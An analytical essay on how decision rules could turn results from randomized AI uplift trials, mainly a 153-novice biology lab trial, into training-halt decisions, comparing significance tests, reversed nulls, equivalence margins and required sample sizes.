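# Decision rules that turn AI uplift trial results into training halts

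## What an uplift trial measures and what a halt rule must decide

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI model and compares how often each group succeeds at a task. The gain in success from having the model is called uplift. Companies and research institutes run these trials mainly to learn whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous things, above all in biology, where the fear is that a chatbot could supply the expertise a would-be attacker lacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, cites a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which the leading model scored 43.8% and virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. Finding out whether a novice can use that knowledge to complete an experiment requires a trial with people, because testing the model alone does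 not measure it.

A training halt is a stop to training more capable AI models, ordered under a rule or agreement. If we measure uplift to learn when AI becomes dangerous, a bad enough trial result might justify a halt. A rule for deciding this must turn an estimate with a wide range of error into a choice to stop or continue training. Luca Righetti, who helped run a trial with 153 novices in 2025, wrote in an essay for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that science is "often messy and full of caveats" while policymakers want a clean yes or no.

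A decision rule, fixed before anyone sees the data, assigns an action to every possible trial result. If a trial has 77 people in one group and 76 in the other, and the scientists count only successes, the first group can have 0 to 77 successes and the second 0 to 76, which makes 78 × 77 = 6,006 possible results. The rule marks each one "halt" or "no halt". Even inconclusive results need one of these marks, because training either continues or stops while the scientists collect more data.

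A halt rule can err in two ways. It can order a halt when the true uplift is below the dangerous level (a false halt), or fail to order one when the true uplift is at or above that level (a missed trigger).

| | True uplift below the dangerous level | True uplift at or above the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Rule orders a halt | False halt | Correct halt |
| Rule orders no halt | Correct decision to continue | Missed trigger |

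The trial gives only a noisy indication of which column applies. Always ordering a halt would avoid every missed trigger, and never ordering one would avoid every false halt, but useful rules lie between these extremes. For a trial of a given size, moving the threshold to make one error rarer makes the other more common. Reducing both requires a larger or better trial.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists legal duties to measure and disclose. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. These duties produce data but leave open what anyone must do about the results. The leading developers' voluntary safety frameworks come closer to a decision rule, since they attach commitments to risk thresholds. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use,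 In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's in-house trials with novices showed notable uplift on bioweapons acquisition, which contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4, a finished model, a stricter safety designation. Righetti also wants companies to think ahead about which trial results should trigger safeguards, but he does not propose halts. Safeguards and halts pose the same statistical problem, but the consequences of a wrong decision differ.

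### A trial with 153 novices

The trial that Righetti helped run is a good case for testing halt rules because it was large for its kind, its designers committed to an analysis in advance, and its result was hard to interpret. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone and without instruction on five laboratory tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks model the work of recreating a virus from its genetic sequence, though the materials were low-risk and the tasks did not form one continuous project.

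The trial randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and 76 to a group without it. Everyone could search the web, watch videos and read textbooks. The AI group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. These included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 at the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they became available during the trial. Firewalls blocked the other group from using AI tools. Before assignment, all participants received four hours of training in using AI, to reduce the effect of differences in familiarity. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

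The team publicly registered its plan before the participants began. The primary endpoint, the single outcome that decides a trial's result, was success at all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus. The plan required all three because someone who fails at any one of them fails at the whole process. The team later changed the planned test and eased one success threshold, in both cases before it learned who had been in which group. The main analysis included all 153 participants, even the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions.

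Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks. So did five of the 76 without it.

### How to read four against five

The success rate was 5.2% with AI (4 of 77 participants) and 6.6% without it (5 of 76). Two common ways to compare such rates are the risk ratio and the percentage-point difference. The risk ratio is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it, here 0.79; a value of 1 would mean no difference and a value of 2 would mean that AI doubled the rate. The percentage-point difference is the rate with AI minus the rate without it, here minus 1.4 points. The AI group did slightly worse, but this is weak evidence because, as Active Site put it in a plain-language summary, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

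A confidence interval shows how far this kind of luck could have moved the estimate. It is a range calculated so that, over many repeated trials, it would contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. For the risk ratio, Hong and colleagues give an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. At the low end, a novice with AI is about a quarter as likely to succeed as one without it, and at the high end, more than two and a half times as likely. If the true success rate without AI were exactly the observed 6.6%, the rate with AI would be roughly 1.6% at the low end and 17% at the high end. The data are therefore compatible with AI hindering novices and with AI helping them considerably.

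The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as favorable to AI as the one observed. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them in the AI group. If AI made no difference, those nine would fall into the two groups by chance, like coin tosses, and four or more would land in the AI group 75.9% of the time. This is the reported P value of 0.759. The test is one-sided, meaning it checks only for a benefit from AI. By convention, and by the team's own plan, a result counts as statistically significant when P falls below 0.05. A P value of 0.759 does not mean there is a 76% probability that AI gives no uplift, because the calculation assumes no uplift from the start. A modest uplift could easily have produced the same result.

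A halt rule can reach different conclusions from the same trial depending on whether it measures uplift as a difference or a ratio. A panel of forecasters had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 points and a risk ratio of 2.25. The trial's interval for the difference runs from minus 9.9 to plus 6.9 points, which rules out a 15-point gain by a wide margin, but its interval for the ratio includes 2.25. The results differ because so few people succeeded without AI. When the starting rate is around 6%, doubling it adds only about 6 points. Setting the dangerous level at 15 percentage points, which Righetti offers in passing as an example of a larger uplift, would therefore lead to a different reading of the same nine successes than setting it at a doubling. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

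The form of the rule matters as much as the scale. This trial would not lead to a halt under a rule that requires one only when uplift is statistically significant. It would under a rule that requires a halt unless the interval for the risk ratio excludes a doubling, because the interval's upper limit, 2.62, is above 2. Both rules are consistent with the data, but they set different defaults for when the data are inconclusive.

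### Why the data were thin

Power is the probability that a trial finds a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. It depends on how many people take part, how large the effect is and how common success is. The team's planning simulations put success on the core tasks at 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would give 90% power.

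The forecasters were less optimistic about novices but still expected a clear gain. The 12% and 27% figures above come from a panel of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

Both sets of expectations were far too high. If the planning figures had been right, the trial would have produced about 45 successes on the core tasks, but it produced nine. Hong and colleagues suggest that the work was much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot runs had indicated. They recalculated the power using the success rate they saw in the group without AI, and expressed the result in odds ratios. Odds are successes divided by failures, so five successes and 71 failures make odds of about 0.07. An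 odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. It is close to a risk ratio when success is rare, but the two differ more as success becomes more common.

The trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. From a starting rate of 6.6%, those odds ratios mean that about 12% and 17% of people with AI succeed, respectively. If AI had truly doubled the odds, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about 64% of the time. Anyone who considers a doubling dangerous but orders a halt only on a significant result would therefore fail to order a needed halt just as often. If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about 27% of the time. These figures are uncertain because the starting rate they assume comes from five people.

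The trial was still informative. It was a respectable size for the field, since the median number of participants was 110 across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. Righetti reports that the result surprised most of the domain experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The trial was good evidence against the very large effects that people had predicted, at least when effects are measured in percentage points, but poor evidence about smaller effects.

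After the planned analysis, the team fitted a Bayesian model to the data. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each size of uplift before the data come in, and uses the data to update it into a posterior. The model pooled all five tasks so that data from tasks many people succeeded at could sharpen the estimate for tasks where few did. For the core sequence, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability) of 0.69 to 2.35, and a 77.8% probability that AI helped at all. For a hypothetical further task of the same general kind, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit.

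The raw comparison points slightly against AI, and the pooled model points moderately in its favour. The pooled estimate is probably closer to the truth because it uses far more of the laboratory data. But it is a weaker basis for a rule, because the team chose the model after the fact and the model helps only if AI's effect on one task is informative about its effect on another. Hong and colleagues' claim that their estimates exclude average uplift above about 2.6-fold rests on that assumption, and it concerns a typical single task, not the completion of a whole workflow.

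### The choice of endpoint

The pooled estimate leans towards a benefit because the estimates for several of the separate tasks did. The table gives results for the primary endpoint and the four tasks the plan listed as secondary outcomes.

| Endpoint | Success with AI | Success without AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
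| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

No row shows a statistically significant difference. Cell culture comes close, and its interval is by far the narrowest because well over half the participants succeeded at it, so the comparison rests on 95 successes instead of nine. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. When the team broke the tasks into small steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22, all but the last step of molecular cloning. These steps are not independent evidence, since someone who never begins a task misses every step in it. Still, the pattern would be hard to explain if AI were of no use. It helped people start tasks and make progress, but it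 did not visibly help more of them finish.

An endpoint can also lie outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, drawn from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. Scores on the eighth were similar (0.53 with AI and 0.58 without), and the researchers' favoured explanation is that they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to add.

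Ten of the study's participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of being assigned at random, and the study relied partly on trust that participants in the condition without AI did not use it. But the effect is so large, and the interval so far from 1, that no plausible correction for these weaknesses would reduce it to the level of the laboratory result. The novices also weren't getting all they could from the models, since the models alone often outperformed the novices using them.

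In mid-2025, a halt rule would thus have been applied to a large, unmistakable uplift if its endpoint was accuracy at the computer, but to four successes against five if its endpoint was completion of the laboratory work. Chan and colleagues compare the two results and read them as a sign that uplift is greater for digital analysis than for physical work, though they warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. The warning is sound, and it leaves whoever writes a halt rule with an awkward choice. Completing the laboratory work is much closer to the feared harm, but novices do it so rarely that trials of affordable size will keep producing wide intervals. Answers at a computer are plentiful enough to give precise estimates, but what they measure may or may not lead to harm.

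### Newer models

The laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to find out why the models had helped so little. It focused on the cloning task, particularly a preparatory choice that participants make on screen before touching any equipment. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made this choice correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted.

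If that is right, a good part of what looked like poor lab technique was bad advice. The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, as the reanalysis acknowledges, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. But bad advice tends to go away as models improve, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, also reports gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on a new set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting laboratory data. It tested models without people, though, and the experience of 2025 is a reason not to infer uplift directly from such scores.

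Evidence on novices doing laboratory work has not kept pace with the models. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still rely on the 153-person trial when they discuss such work. That trial cost $1.9 million, which is little by industry standards, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. In the essay for METR, Righetti proposes running trials on a separate track, perhaps twice a year, and using each one to check the quicker tests that companies carry out at every release. He says this works only if a company can still tighten the safeguards on a model after releasing it and the risk in the months between trials is tolerable. The delay is a bigger problem for a training halt, which applies to models that do not exist yet, based on results from models that their makers have already replaced.

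## Significance tests as a trigger, and who bears the burden of proof

The simplest halt rule stops training if a one-sided significance test rejects "no uplift" at the 5% level, and otherwise lets it continue. "No uplift" is the null hypothesis, the claim presumed true until the data make it implausible.

The rule also has to specify the outcome, which participants to include and the statistical test. These choices could change the verdict in the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues also ran a separate analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded at cell culture, against 40 of 64 without it, which gives a P value of 0.025. If the rule said only "halt if the trial shows significant uplift", one side could cite that figure and the other could cite 0.759. The rule used here follows the choices the team made before it knew who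 was in which group. It measures success at all three core tasks, includes everyone who was assigned to a group and uses Fisher's exact test.

### The test on nine successes

Fisher's exact test takes the total number of successes, here nine, as given. If AI made no difference, any nine of the 153 participants would be as likely as any other nine to be the ones who succeed, and the probability that exactly k of them come from the AI group would be

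P(k) = C(77, k) × C(76, 9 − k) / C(153, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The formula gives 25.1% for four successes in the AI group, 25.4% for five, 16.7% for six, 6.9% for seven, 1.6% for eight and 0.2% for nine. These add up to the reported P value of 0.759, far above 0.05, so the rule orders no halt. With nine successes in all, it would have ordered one only if at least eight had come from the AI group.

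With the control group still at five successes, the AI group would have needed 13 successes out of 77 to trigger a halt (P = 0.041). That is a success rate of 16.9%, or 2.6 times the rate without AI. With 12 successes, the AI group's rate would have been 2.4 times the control group's, but P would have been 0.064 and training would have continued.

This threshold depends on how many people in the control group happen to succeed. Five successes with AI would have been enough if nobody in the control group had succeeded, and seven if one person had. The threshold also depends on the test. The team first registered a z-test, which relies on an approximation that works well in large samples, and switched to Fisher's test because so few people succeeded. Under the z-test, 12 successes with AI against five in the control group would have triggered a halt. The rule would still have triggered a halt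 under either test if the forecasters' median predictions had come true, with about 21 successes in the AI group and nine in the control group.

Hong and colleagues' power figure implies a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds, but that is close to the z-test's miss rate and probably understates the rate for this rule. Because successes come in whole numbers, Fisher's test has a true false-positive rate below its nominal 5%, which makes it less likely to detect a real effect. With a 6.6% success rate without AI, the rule would miss a doubling of the odds about 76% of the time in a trial of this size. If AI tripled the odds, it would still miss the effect about four times in ten. If AI made no difference, it would trigger a halt only about 2% of the time.

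### From "not significant" to "safe"

A verdict of "no halt" is easy to hear as "safe". Spelled out, the argument would run like this:

1. The trial produced no statistically significant uplift.
2. If a trial produces no statistically significant uplift, then the true uplift for its participants is too small to be dangerous.
3. If the uplift is too small to be dangerous for these participants, it is too small to be dangerous for the people who might misuse AI.
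4. If current models give no dangerous uplift, it is safe to train more capable ones.

The first flaw in the argument is the inference from "not significant" to "too small to be dangerous". That inference would be reasonable if the trial had been almost certain to detect a dangerous uplift. At the success rates the team planned for, the trial had 90% power, so a non-significant result would have been at least nine times as likely if AI made no difference as if it gave the expected uplift. At the success rates the team actually saw, a non-significant result would occur about 98% of the time if AI made no difference and about 76% of the time if it doubled the odds. The first figure is only 1.3 times the second, so the result barely helps distinguish the two possibilities.

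Results from current models are also weak evidence about future ones. Hong and colleagues note that newer models specialised in biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed still expected success with AI to rise, from a median forecast of 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 to 11% in 2030.

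Someone who favours the significance rule can drop this argument and still defend the rule by saying that a decision not to halt was never meant to certify safety, and that a measure as costly as a halt needs positive evidence behind it. That is a claim about who should bear the burden of proof, and it needs its own defence.

### How people read the null result

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of its trial for general readers, reports "some confidence" that there was no large effect and adds that a larger sample would be needed to measure the effect precisely. It puts the uplift for an average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times, a range that includes a doubling. In a 2026 essay for METR, Luca Righetti takes the trial as a sign that the risk is lower than most experts had thought, but warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do for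 people outside them. Participants may be slow to learn how to use the models well, and it can take months for others to build useful tools on top of a model. He therefore does not want trials to be the only basis for judging risk.

Parry and colleagues had asked the forecasters for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This restraint seems sensible, because the trial ruled out the gain in percentage points they had expected but provided little evidence about smaller ones. Other readers went further and concluded that any uplift for novices in the laboratory was too small to be dangerous, which is the faulty step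 in the argument above.

Some critics objected that the trial tested novices, when experts should benefit from a better model first because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. By the time novices can complete the whole workflow with a model's help, people with partial training may have been using models to get past their own obstacles for years. Past attackers were often trained, too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. The usual reply is that there are vastly more novices than biologists, so even if malice is equally rare in both groups, most malicious people will be novices.

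The reply is a good reason to keep testing novices, but it does not justify inferring from a null result that there is no danger. If experts gain first, a large uplift among novices would be alarming whatever happened with experts, but a small one would leave open how much experts gained. No choice of test or significance level can settle that question.

### Presuming danger instead

The null hypothesis does not have to be "no uplift". The rule could presume that AI at least doubles the success rate, and order a halt unless the trial disproves this at the 5% level. (Why a doubling, and not some other amount, is a question about margins.)

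The Active Site result would not meet this standard. If AI truly doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would produce a result at least this unfavourable to AI about 7% of the time, using the method behind the trial's published interval for the risk ratio. An exact calculation in the style of Fisher's test, for a doubling of the odds, gives about 15%. Both figures are above 5%, so the presumption stands and the rule requires a halt, even though the AI group did slightly worse than the group without AI.

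Reversing the null swaps the error that the rule limits:

| | Presume no uplift | Presume at least a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule orders a halt | Only if the trial disproves "no uplift" | Unless the trial disproves "at least a doubling" |
| Error held to 5% or less | A halt when AI makes no difference | No halt when AI at least doubles success |
| Error that depends on the trial's size | Missed triggers | False halts |
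| Who gains from a small trial | Those who want training to continue | Those who want a halt |
| Verdict on 4 of 77 against 5 of 76 | No halt | Halt |

Under either rule, the error rate that the significance level doesn't cap is large. With a trial of this size, the ordinary rule would miss a doubling of the odds about three times in four, and the reversed rule would trigger a halt about two times in three even if AI made no difference. The trial is too small to keep both error rates low, so the choice of null hypothesis determines which one stays high.

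The choice of rule also changes a developer's incentive to run a good trial. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. Suppose a developer who wanted to keep training ran a trial with five people in each group. Under the ordinary rule, a halt would require at least four successes with AI and none without, or five with AI and one without. If AI doubled the odds of success from the starting rate seen in the Active Site trial, that would happen in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so the developer could comply with the rule at almost no risk of a halt. Under the reversed rule, the same trial would be useless to the developer, who would have a strong reason to recruit more people.

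Careless trials are a harder problem than small ones. Some kinds of carelessness add noise, which has the same effect as a smaller sample, but others make the two groups more alike. In the Active Site trial, four people in the control group admitted to occasional use of AI (leaving them out did not change the conclusions), two people in the AI group left within 48 hours without ever using it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Lapses like these make uplift look smaller than it would be among determined users. That helps a developer who wants to avoid a halt under the ordinary rule, and also under the reversed rule, because a smaller apparent uplift makes a doubling easier to disprove. Reversing the null therefore removes the incentive to run a small trial, but a developer can still gain from training participants badly or letting the control group use AI.

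### Who should carry the burden

Charles Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, points out that standard tests give one of two actions a "privileged status". In medicine, the privileged action is to keep the existing treatment, so a company with a new drug has to prove that the drug is better. A halt rule that copied this convention would privilege continued training, so the burden of proof would fall on everyone else before an AI company had to stop. Statistics doesn't determine which action should be privileged, and it would be a mistake to choose one merely because it is the default in statistical software.

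The case for presuming no uplift rests on the harm of halting without evidence. Under the reversed rule, a halt would stop work on models that have many uses besides biology, often when there was no uplift to find. Someone can also always name another group of users or another dangerous task, and each would need its own trial. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run than the one with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define. If the presumption of danger covered experts as well, no developer could currently disprove it, so the halt would continue indefinitely.

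The best reply is that a developer can do something about false halts, while the public can do little about missed triggers. A developer who believes a model is harmless can pay for a trial several times as large, and the Active Site trial cost only $1.9 million. However, money won't quickly solve the main obstacle to more trials, which Righetti says is finding people who can run them well. Still, a rule that makes developers want good trials would probably draw more people into the work.

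The argument for presuming danger is that waiting for proof could allow a pandemic, which nobody can undo, whereas a company can resume a halted training run. The Active Site trial took over a year of preparation and work, and a significance test on a trial of that size would miss most doublings. Righetti similarly wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop.

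Those who would presume no uplift can reply that a training halt does nothing about the uplift the trial measured, because people can go on using the tested models. Stricter safeguards would reduce that danger directly, while a halt only prevents a further increase that no one has measured. I find this the strongest point on that side, and it suggests that the burden of proof should depend on the action. It is reasonable to require safeguards unless a developer can show that uplift is small, because safeguards are fairly cheap and companies can relax them later. A halt costs more and addresses the danger less directly, so it is harder to justify merely because a developer has not shown that uplift is small.

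That does not justify the 5% test. Manski also describes a way to choose between two treatments that puts the burden of proof on neither: pick whichever did better in the trial, however small the difference. He and Aleksey Tetenov compared this with common tests across many sample sizes and found that its worst-case loss was always much closer to the best achievable. A halt rule based on the same idea would trigger a halt whenever the observed uplift exceeded the dangerous level, so it would not trigger one here, where the observed risk ratio was 0.79. But Manski's result assumes that, for a given difference in success rates, mistakes in either direction are equally bad, and few people think a needless halt is as bad as a pandemic.

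### Whether there is an effect, and whether it matters

Even if everyone agreed that those who want a halt should bear the burden of proof, the ordinary rule would have another weakness. It tests whether there is any uplift, while the decision depends on whether the uplift is large enough to matter. The American Statistical Association warns that a P value "does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result". Manski's later paper, *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), quotes this warning and objects that tests cap the probability of an error without regard to how much harm the error would do.

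The effect size that triggers a halt under this rule depends on how many people took part in the trial. One can defend the rule on the grounds that only a large effect reaches significance in a small trial. With five successes in the control group, the observed risk ratio has to be about 2.6, which many people would call dangerous. But with 10,000 people in each group and a success rate of 6.6% without AI, a ratio of about 1.09 would be enough. The rule would then halt training because AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 7.2%, even though it let training continue when AI raised the rate from 6.6% to 15.6% in the smaller trial.

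Those two verdicts are hard to defend together. Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought that even a fivefold uplift, from 5% to 25%, would only about double the risk of a large outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Those forecasts may be wrong, but they suggest that a gain of half a percentage point is not worth a halt. If a rule presumes no uplift, the amount of uplift that triggers a halt depends on the recruitment budget, whereas a rule that presumes dangerous uplift requires someone to decide first how much uplift is dangerous.

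## Equivalence margins: showing that uplift is small enough

A halt rule under which a model is presumed dangerous must specify the largest acceptable uplift. Drug regulators call this kind of limit a margin. Training continues only if the trial rules out an uplift as large as the margin.

Regulators use margins mainly to judge new drugs when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. An equivalence test checks whether two treatments differ by less than the margin in either direction. A non-inferiority test checks only that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by the margin or more. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also covers trials of "non-inferior safety", which aim to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount. An uplift trial has the same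 structure if access to AI is the treatment and a novice's success at the dangerous task is the side effect.

### From two tests to one

The standard equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure, which the statistician Donald Schuirmann described in 1987. For a risk ratio and a margin of M, it has three steps:

1. Test the claim that AI cuts the success rate to 1/M of the control group's rate or less.
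2. Test the claim that AI multiplies the success rate by M or more.
3. Declare equivalence only if the data reject both claims.

If each test has a 2.5% error rate, the whole procedure does too. The true ratio cannot be at or beyond both margins at once, so a false finding of equivalence requires one particular test to be wrong.

A 95% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. It contains every ratio that the data do not reject at the 2.5% level on either side, so both claims are rejected exactly when the whole interval lies between 1/M and M.

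A halt rule needs only the upper half of this procedure, because nobody would stop training over the possibility that AI makes novices worse. With a margin of 4, an equivalence test requires the whole interval to lie between 0.25 and 4. The Active Site trial, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, would fail because AI might have cut novices' success to less than a quarter. The sensible rule is to continue training only if the upper end of the 95% interval lies below the margin. This rule tests the reversed null hypothesis, with an explicit margin, at the 2.5% level that drug regulators normally use.

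A rule with an equivalence margin lets training continue even when AI clearly helps, as long as the uplift is below the margin. Among the 128 participants with good attendance in the Active Site trial, the AI group did significantly better at cell culture, with a risk ratio of 1.28 (approximate 95% interval 1.02 to 1.60). A rule that halts on any significant uplift would stop training on this result, but a margin of 2 would allow it to continue because the whole interval is below 2.

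### One trial, opposite verdicts

On the primary endpoint, success at all three core tasks, the verdict depends on which margin the rule contains and on which scale:

| Margin | Upper bound in the Active Site trial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio of 2.0 | 2.62 | Halt |
| Risk ratio of 2.8 | 2.62 | Continue |
| Gain of 5 percentage points | 6.9 points | Halt |
| Gain of 10 percentage points | 6.9 points | Continue |

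The 6.9 comes from a method by Robert Newcombe, which starts from a separate interval for each group's success rate. The AI group's rate was 5.2%, and the upper end of its interval is 12.6%, 7.4 points higher. The control group's rate was 6.6%, and the lower end of its interval is 2.8%, about 3.7 points lower. The method squares these two distances, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 8.3 points. Adding that to the observed difference of minus 1.4 points gives 6.9.

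With five successes in the control group, the trial could have ruled out a doubling (a margin of 2) only if the AI group had two or fewer. Even if AI made no difference, a trial of this size would fail to rule out a doubling at the 2.5% level about four times out of five.

A doubling and a 10-point gain are the same margin only when the control group's rate is 10%. The doubling is stricter at lower rates, as here, and the 10-point gain is stricter at higher rates.

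The low success rate also gives a wide interval for the ratio and a fairly narrow one for the difference. The ratio's precision depends mostly on the number of successes, and nine successes leave a lot of room for chance. The difference can be measured more precisely because individual outcomes vary little when nearly everyone fails.

Both verdicts reverse for cell culture, a task at which most people succeeded. In the full sample, the upper bound for the ratio was 1.62, which passes a margin of 2. The interval for the difference, by Newcombe's method, runs from about −2 to +28 percentage points, so its upper end exceeds a margin of 10 points and the result fails.

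A drug regulator would not accept any of the passes in the table as evidence. Active Site designed its trial to look for a benefit and set no margin in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), rejects a finding of non-inferiority when the trial failed to show superiority and someone chose the margin after seeing the results. The European draft cautions just as strongly against such findings. The upper bound of 2.62 is already public, so anyone who now proposes a margin of 2.8 knows that the result will pass.

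### A useless trial can pass

If the tasks had been so hard that nobody in either group completed them, the upper bound on the difference would have been about 4.8 points by Newcombe's method. The trial would have passed even a 5-point margin, although it would have shown almost nothing about AI.

Drug regulators call this problem a lack of assay sensitivity, meaning that a trial could not have detected a difference even if one existed. Under US regulations, a company that claims two drugs are similar must assess whether its trial could have detected a difference between them, because similar results can mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. Similar success rates in an uplift trial can likewise mean that AI doesn't help or that nothing could have helped in the time available.

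A ratio margin gives some protection, because with no successes in the control group the upper bound on the ratio is infinite and the trial fails. A halt rule that uses percentage points would need an explicit safeguard, such as a minimum number of successes in the control group. A better safeguard would be a third group given help that is known to work, such as a human tutor. The EMA considers a three-group design scientifically ideal for drugs, since comparing the old drug with a placebo shows directly whether the trial can detect an effect. If tutored novices did no better than untutored ones, a small difference between the AI group and the control group would not be reassuring.

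Counting dropouts as failures can also make uplift look smaller. Active Site did this for the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, which is normal practice. If equal shares drop out of both groups, the ratio stays about the same but the difference in percentage points shrinks. FDA warns that including everyone is cautious in a trial that looks for a benefit but can produce a false pass in a non-inferiority trial. EMA still wants the main analysis to include all participants, because leaving people out introduces other biases. A halt rule could reasonably require a pass both with and without the dropouts.

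### How many people it takes

The number of people needed to rule out a margin follows from the size of the random error. Let p be the success rate without AI, and n the number of people in each group. If AI makes no difference, both groups succeed at rate p, and the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is roughly

√(2(1 − p) / (np)).

Statisticians use the logarithm because its errors are close to symmetrical. The upper end of a 95% interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. For the trial to pass 80% of the time, there has to be room for a further 0.84 standard errors of bad luck. The logarithm of the margin must therefore be at least 2.8 standard errors above zero, and solving for n gives

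n = 2(1 − p)/p × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln M)².

For a margin of D on the difference scale, with D written as a proportion, the same reasoning gives

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / D².

The table applies these formulas to a control group with a 5% success rate. Anthropic has used the ratios of 2.8 and 5 in interpreting its own uplift trials.

| Margin | People per group | People in total | Expected successes per group |
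|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10 points | 75 | 150 | 4 |
| Gain of 5 points | 300 | 600 | 15 |
| Risk ratio of 5 | 115 | 230 | 6 |
| Risk ratio of 2.8 | 280 | 560 | 14 |
| Risk ratio of 2.0 | 620 | 1,240 | 31 |
| Risk ratio of 1.8 | 865 | 1,730 | 43 |
| Risk ratio of 1.3 | 4,330 | 8,660 | 217 |

The figures are approximate, especially where the formula expects only a handful of successes.

If the success rate without AI is 5%, a gain of 5 points and a doubling both mean a success rate of 10% with AI, but ruling out the doubling takes about twice as many people. It requires comparing the AI group's rate with twice the control group's rate, and doubling the control group's rate also doubles its random error. Ruling out a 5-point gain requires adding a fixed 5 points to the control group's rate, which leaves its random error unchanged.

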